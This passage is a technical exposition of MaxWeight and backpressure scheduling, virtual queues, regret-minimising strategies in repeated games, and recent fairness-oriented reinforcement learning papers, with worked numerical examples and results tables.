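Let L be half the sum of the squared backlogs. Engineers call its expected change over one period the Lyapunov drift. If λᵢ is the average number of arrivals at queue i, the drift is at most

B + ΣQᵢ(λᵢ − E[bᵢ]),

where the constant B covers the squared arrivals and services. The planner controls only the bᵢ, so the action with the largest ΣQᵢbᵢ makes this bound as low as possible.

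The Qᵢ are the marginal weights of the squared penalty. The education office got a misleading tie when it used such weights to move whole teachers. The error hardly matters when queues are long, because it stays below a fixed size while the weights keep growing.

MaxWeight keeps the average backlog bounded whenever some plan could do so with capacity to spare. Suppose a fixed plan that ignores the backlogs would serve each queue ε jobs per period faster than jobs arrive. MaxWeight makes the bound on the drift at least as low as that plan would, so the drift is at most B − εΣQᵢ. Since L cannot fall below zero, its long-run average drift cannot be negative, so the long-run average of the total backlog is at most B/ε.

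In the clinic, suppose a new patient joins the first list with probability 0.4 per session and the second with probability 0.8. A doctor who spent 8/15 of sessions on the first list and 7/15 on the second would have spare capacity of 2/15 of a patient per session on each list. B is at most half of 1.2 + 4, or 2.6, so under MaxWeight the two lists together average at most 2.6 ÷ (2/15) = 19.5 patients. If the probabilities rise to 0.45 and 0.9, the spare capacity halves and the bound rises to about 40. The doctor can apply MaxWeight without knowing any of these probabilities.

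In a network, a job that leaves one queue may join another. The weight is then the backlog at the first queue minus the backlog at the second, and engineers call the rule backpressure. Moving one job from a longer queue to a shorter one is a Pigou–Dalton transfer, so backpressure evens out the backlogs as it moves jobs towards the exit.

The guarantee covers backlogs but not delays, which can still be long. Neely describes a single packet that enters an otherwise empty network and circles without ever arriving, because no backlog builds up behind it. The potential stays tiny because it depends on how many jobs are waiting, not how long each has waited.

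Finding the action with the largest weighted sum can also be hard, for instance when wireless links interfere. A planner who always gets at least 80% of the largest sum can still keep the queues stable for loads up to 80% of capacity. If the shortfall never exceeds a fixed amount, the planner loses no capacity, though delays may grow. The rule therefore still works when the backlog figures are slightly outdated.

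### Virtual queues

The same rule can enforce long-run targets that involve no real queue. Suppose a specialist can visit one school a day, and the office wants school A to get at least three visits every ten days on average and school B at least five. The office keeps an account for each school, which engineers call a virtual queue. Every day it adds 0.3 to A's account and 0.5 to B's, and it subtracts 1 for each visit, without letting the account go below zero.

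MaxWeight sends the specialist to whichever school the office owes more. Starting from empty accounts, the balances soon alternate between (0.6, 0.5) and (0.3, 1.0), and each school gets a visit every other day, which meets both targets.

Neely (2010), in *Stability and Capacity Regions for Discrete Time Queueing Networks*, explains why controlling the accounts is enough. Stopping an account at zero can only raise its balance. Over T days the balance therefore grows by at least the visits owed minus the visits made, so

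average owed − average made ≤ (final balance − starting balance)/T.

If the right-hand side tends to zero, the school gets at least its target on average, even if the balance grows without bound. For example, a balance of √T would reach 100 visits after 10,000 days, but the shortfall would be only a hundredth of a visit per day. Neely calls a queue rate stable if its backlog divided by time tends to zero, and strongly stable if its average backlog stays finite. A queue with random arrivals and services is rate stable even when arrivals and services are equal on average, but strong stability usually needs spare capacity. An office that promises only to meet the target on average could therefore leave a school waiting for longer and longer stretches.

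The planner can also account for costs by minimising the drift bound plus V times the cost of each action. If a visit costs 1 and V is 10, the specialist stays at home until the office owes some school ten visits. A larger V lets the planner wait longer for times when actions cost less. The average cost is within B/V of the lowest possible, while the backlogs grow in proportion to V.

### How the plain total can fail

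Choosing one step at a time can fail badly with a different score. Meyn (2007), in *Stability and Asymptotic Optimality of Generalized MaxWeight Policies*, gives the example of two workstations in a row, where the score is a weighted total of waiting jobs and a job counts for more at the second station than at the first. Finishing a job at the first station moves it to the second queue and raises the total. A planner who minimises the total one step at a time therefore never runs the first station, and its queue grows for ever. If the weights are equal, moving the job leaves the total unchanged, so the planner still has no reason to move it.

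The plain total fails more severely in a network that Rybko and Stolyar studied. Two kinds of job pass through two stations in opposite directions, each with its first stage at one station and its final stage at the other. Only the final stage removes a job from the system, so a planner who minimises the total at every step always gives final stages priority.

Suppose that one job of each kind arrives every hour, a first stage takes 6 minutes and a final stage takes 36. Each station has only 42 minutes of work per hour. Now let 100 jobs of the first kind be waiting at station 1, and the rest of the system be empty. Station 1 quickly passes them on, and station 2 is busy with their final stages for 150 hours. During that time it starts no jobs of the second kind, and 150 of these pile up. The stations then swap roles, and the next pile has 225 jobs. Each pile is 50% larger than the one before,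 although both stations have spare capacity.

Under backpressure, station 2 would switch much earlier. A first stage is six times as fast as a final stage, so when station 1 has no final stages waiting, the first stage has the larger weight once the second kind's queue exceeds a sixth of the first kind's. Station 2 would then send station 1 final stages to do instead of leaving it without any.

Meyn traces the difference to the marginal weight of an empty queue. Under squared penalties this weight is zero, so moving a job into an empty queue adds almost nothing to the penalty, and the planner keeps every station supplied. Under the plain total, the first job in a queue counts as much as the hundredth. If jobs were divisible like water, the total would be safe too, because each station could feed the next exactly as fast as the next one drains.

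One of Meyn's repairs replaces each backlog x with

x + θ(e^(−x/θ) − 1).

With θ = 10, a backlog of 1 counts as 0.05, a backlog of 10 as 3.7 and a backlog of 100 as 90. The new penalty is strictly convex, has zero slope at an empty queue and is nearly linear for long queues. Meyn shows that scores corrected this way keep the queues stable under a variety of general conditions. Squares remain the safest simple choice for stability, but Meyn warns that MaxWeight can perform poorly because it uses so little information about the network.

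### Regrets as deficits

In a repeated game, a player's regret about an action is the extra payoff that always playing it would have earned, with everyone else's moves unchanged. The player has a vector of regrets, one for each action, and wants each to be small when averaged over many rounds. The convex penalty is used only to keep every regret small, since nobody suffers these deficits and spreading them evenly has no value in itself.

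Hannan found a strategy in 1957 that makes every positive regret vanish on average. Hart and Mas-Colell (1999), in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, build a whole family of such strategies from potentials. Let Rₖ be the accumulated regret about action k, and let g be a smooth convex penalty that rises with positive regret. The player chooses action k with probability

pₖ = g′(Rₖ)/Σg′(Rⱼ).

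Suppose the others' moves make action k worth uₖ in the next round. The player expects to earn Σpⱼuⱼ, so Rₖ changes by uₖ − Σpⱼuⱼ. For small changes, the potential Σg(Rₖ) therefore changes by

Σg′(Rₖ)uₖ − (Σg′(Rₖ))(Σpⱼuⱼ) = 0.

The two terms cancel because the probabilities are proportional to the slopes. The others cannot prevent this, whatever they do.

With squared penalties and regrets of 6 and 2, for example, the player chooses the first action three quarters of the time. The regrets change by +0.25 and −0.75 if only the first action pays 1 in the next round, and by −0.25 and +0.75 if only the second does. Weighted by 6 and 2, the changes add up to zero in both cases.

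In general, this weighted sum must never be positive. This requirement is a form of Blackwell's condition, from David Blackwell's 1956 theorem on games with vector payoffs. There, a player tries to steer the average payoff vector into a target set, which here contains every vector with no positive regret. Blackwell used the ordinary distance to the set, which corresponds to a potential built from squares. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that other potentials also work if their slopes change continuously and the strategy always does better against the others' past play than the player has done on average so far. In one of their examples, the directions do not come from any potential, and an opponent can keep the average circling the target without reaching it.

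The two extremes of the power family fail. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If one player always chooses the action with the largest regret, a strategy economists call fictitious play, an opponent who foresees this can choose the other action every time. The player then earns nothing, although one of the two actions would have earned 1 at least half the time.

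A player who minimises the plain total of the positive regrets gives every action with positive regret the same probability, however small the regret. In the same game, an opponent can keep one average regret near a third for ever. All powers strictly between these extremes work, because their slopes fall smoothly to zero as a regret approaches zero.

### Squares and exponentials

Using the sum of squared positive regrets as the measure of total regret leads to regret matching, in which the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, each round adds at most N to this sum, where N is the number of actions. After n rounds the sum is at most nN, so no regret exceeds √(nN).

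An exponential penalty gives exponential weights, with probabilities proportional to e^(ηRₖ). The potential (1/η) ln Σe^(ηRₖ), which has the same form as the Kolm–Pollak measure, bounds the regrets because it is never below the largest one. It starts at (ln N)/η and grows by at most η/2 per round, so with the best η for n rounds, no regret exceeds √(2n ln N).

The table gives both bounds for 10,000 rounds, counting the player's expected payoff in each round.

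| Number of actions | Squares | Exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141 | 118 |
| 10 | 316 | 215 |
| 1,000 | 3,162 | 372 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 526 |

With a million actions, the bound for squares is useless, because no regret can exceed 10,000 in 10,000 rounds. A sharper argument halves the figures for exponentials. Squares do worse because their bound must allow for one action accounting for the whole sum, even though the sum may consist of many moderate regrets. Higher powers narrow the gap. With 1,000 actions, a power of about 14 lowers the bound to roughly 590.

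However, exponential weights need a well-chosen η, and the best value depends on the number of rounds. If η stays fixed, the bound still allows an average regret of η/2 after any number of rounds. Regret matching has no parameter like η to choose, and it gives no probability to actions with negative regret while any action has positive regret.

Adding the same amount to every regret leaves exponential weights unchanged, just as raising every school's target equally leaves the ranking by exponential penalties unchanged. The player's choice therefore depends only on what each action would have earned, not on the player's own past earnings. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no strategy in their class can have this property and still make every positive regret vanish. A fixed amount of smoothing brings the regrets only close to zero, although smoothing that changes over time can bring them to zero.

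### Fair averages and average fairness

Averaging over time or chance complicates judgments of fairness. Suppose an office can either toss a coin to choose between deficits of (8, 0) and (0, 8), or accept (5, 5) for certain. The coin toss gives expected deficits of (4, 4), which Lorenz-dominate (5, 5). But the sum of squared deficits is 64 however the coin lands, compared with 50 for the certain option.

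The order of the two steps causes the disagreement. For the coin toss, averaging before squaring gives 32, while squaring before averaging gives 64. With squares, the difference equals the total variance of the deficits, here 16 for each school.

If the office tosses the coin every week, each school's average deficit approaches 4, and alternating between the schools makes it exactly 4. Judging by these averages is reasonable if a good week makes up for a bad one. It is much less reasonable if the office tosses the coin once and the losing school lacks eight teachers for years.

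Scoring only the final outcomes, however, ignores each school's chances. The expected sum of squares is 64 for both the coin toss and an outcome of (8, 0) every time. Many people would call the toss fairer, because it gives both schools a chance at the better outcome. An office that cares about both chances and outcomes could use a weighted sum of the two scores.

When the parties are interchangeable and are judged on their expected returns, the same policy can maximise all the different scores. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, study a platform that coordinates many participants, such as taxis that compete for the same ride requests. They score the participants' expected returns with any symmetric, concave function that never falls when someone gains and that equals the common return when all returns are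 equal. If the participants are identical, the platform can maximise their plain average and assign the roles at random. Random assignment gives everyone the average return, and no function of this kind gives a higher score to an unequal vector than to an equal one with the same average.

For deficits, this means finding the plan with the lowest expected total and randomly assigning people to the positions in it. The resulting vector of expected deficits Lorenz-dominates every other, so no other vector does better under convex penalties, rank weights or the worst-first rule.

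Identical participants also make the computation easier, because the platform only needs to count how many are in each situation. With 100 machines in three possible conditions, there are 5,151 possible counts, compared with 3¹⁰⁰ arrangements if each machine is tracked separately. Tu and colleagues tested their methods on machine replacement and on taxi dispatch and pricing, using New York trip records to calibrate the taxi model. They report that their methods balance fairness and efficiency better than the benchmark methods do.

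The theorem guarantees equal expected earnings, but not compensation for a driver who has a bad year by chance. To equalise actual earnings, a platform would have to keep a running account of each driver's earnings, as with virtual queues, and send the next good trip to the driver furthest behind.

### Policies that remember

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. Its rule for choosing is its policy, and the reward it collects over a run is its return. If the program serves several people or goals, the return is a vector. Unlike deficits, larger returns are better, so fair scores put the largest weight on the smallest return.

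Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply rank weights to expected returns. They argue that a fair policy should depend on what each party has already received. Suppose two parties have received (10, 0) so far, and the weights are 0.8 on the smaller return and 0.2 on the larger. The policy can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). If only future rewards count, these options score 2 and 5, so the even split is better. If past rewards also count, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so the policy should choose (0, 10).

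They also argue for random policies. If the only fixed policies give (8, 0) and (0, 8), each scores 1.6, but a coin toss between them has an expected return of (4, 4) and scores 4. Their examples show that both memory and randomness can help, but they prove only that neither ever hurts, which follows almost at once because a policy can always ignore them.

Randomness also matters for their claim that at least one fair policy is always best for some fixed weighting of the goals. Suppose a third policy gives (3.5, 3.5). When the weights add up to 1, its weighted sum is always 3.5, while (8, 0) or (0, 8) always has a weighted sum of at least 4, so no fixed weighting makes the third policy the best. The claim still holds if random mixtures are allowed, because the coin toss is better than the third policy. But if the program must commit to one fixed policy, the third is the fairest, and a search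 based on fixed weightings would miss it.

Siddique, Li and Cao tested a basic learning method, a version with memory, and a version with both memory and randomness. The tasks were managing sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering three kinds of resource on a grid, and choosing advertisements for seven products. Their methods had the highest fairness scores on all three tasks. The version with both memory and randomness also had the highest average hypervolume, although on the advertising task it led the best older method by only 10.62 to 10.55, with standard deviations of about 2. The comparison did not include Lorenz Conditioned Networks.

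### Changing a policy after training

In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) try to make an existing policy fairer without retraining it. They start with a policy trained to maximise the total reward. They train a second network to estimate, from the returns accumulated so far, how much each action would contribute to a rank-weighted score. In each situation, the program multiplies the old policy's probability for each action by an exponential of this estimate, an update with the same form as exponential weights.

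According to the paper, a fair program must maximise the score of the expected returns, because maximising the expected score cannot ensure fairness. But the paper's own method maximises the expected score. The second network's reward at each step is the increase in the score of the accumulated returns. Over a run, these increases add up to the score of the final returns, so the average total reward across runs is the expected score.

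The stated aim and the trained aim agree if nothing is random, but they can conflict otherwise. Suppose the smaller return has a weight of 2/3 and the larger a weight of 1/3. A coin toss between returns of (8, 0) and (0, 8) then has an expected score of 2.67, while its expected return, (4, 4), scores 4. A certain return of (3, 3) scores 3 either way. The coin toss is therefore better under the stated aim, which scores the expected return, while (3, 3) is better under the trained aim, which uses the expected score. The trained aim may be an advantage for people who care about actual outcomes, but the theorem does not establish the paper's claim.

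On the otter and abalone task, the adjusted policies produced the most balanced populations and the highest minimum, with a competitive total. The results were weaker on a task with four crops that regrow at different speeds. The table gives the average total reward for three standard learning algorithms, with the reward from the least-harvested crop in brackets.

| Algorithm | Trained for the total | Adjusted afterwards | Trained for fairness |
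|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 (0.01) | 804 (0.03) | 483 (52.12) |
| A2C | 600 (0.01) | 695 (0.02) | 614 (0.00) |
| DQN | 530 (0.09) | 639 (0.22) | 619 (0.05) |

The adjustment raised the total every time but barely helped the worst-off crop. With PPO, the three smaller crops together rose from 0.17 to about 81, so nearly all of their gain went to the two in the middle. Training for fairness from the start greatly helped the worst-off crop, but only with PPO, and the total fell by almost a third.

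### Several learners with one fair score

In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) let several programs with separate rewards learn together, and give them all the same alpha-fair score of their expected returns. The score averages over luck within a run before measuring fairness, and over different starting situations afterwards. A coin toss during the run can therefore improve the score, but tossing a coin to decide who starts in the better position cannot.

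The programs improve the score by using its marginal weights, much as MaxWeight uses backlogs. To evaluate a change in its behaviour, a program adds up the effects on every agent's return, with larger alpha-fair weights for agents whose expected returns are lower. If two agents have expected returns of 2 and 6, a gain for the first counts about three times as much as an equal gain for the second at α = 1, and about five times as much at α = 1.5.

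The programs update one at a time in random order, each making only a limited change. Xu and colleagues prove that the common score then never falls, and that the policies the process approaches are Nash equilibria, in which no program could raise the score by changing alone, although several changing together might. The proof assumes positive, bounded rewards and exact calculations, but the methods the researchers tested use approximations.

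They ran two games in which agents collect apples. In Harvest, apples regrow only if the agents leave enough of them, and in CleanUp, they grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In Harvest, the new methods collected slightly more apples than versions trained to maximize the total, and shared them more equally. FMAPPO, an older fair method, matched one of the two new methods on both measures. It collected more apples than the other but shared them less equally. In CleanUp, the new methods collected hardly any more apples than the versions trained to maximize the total, and FMAPPO seemed to do better than both.

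A higher α generally led to more equal shares, but learning became unstable when α exceeded 1. In CleanUp, one method's harvest repeatedly collapsed at α = 1.5. Xu and colleagues explain that the weights of successful agents then nearly vanish, so the common score depends mostly on the worst learner. If that agent stops exploring or gets stuck, the updates for the whole group become erratic. Making the updates smaller only partly solved the instability.
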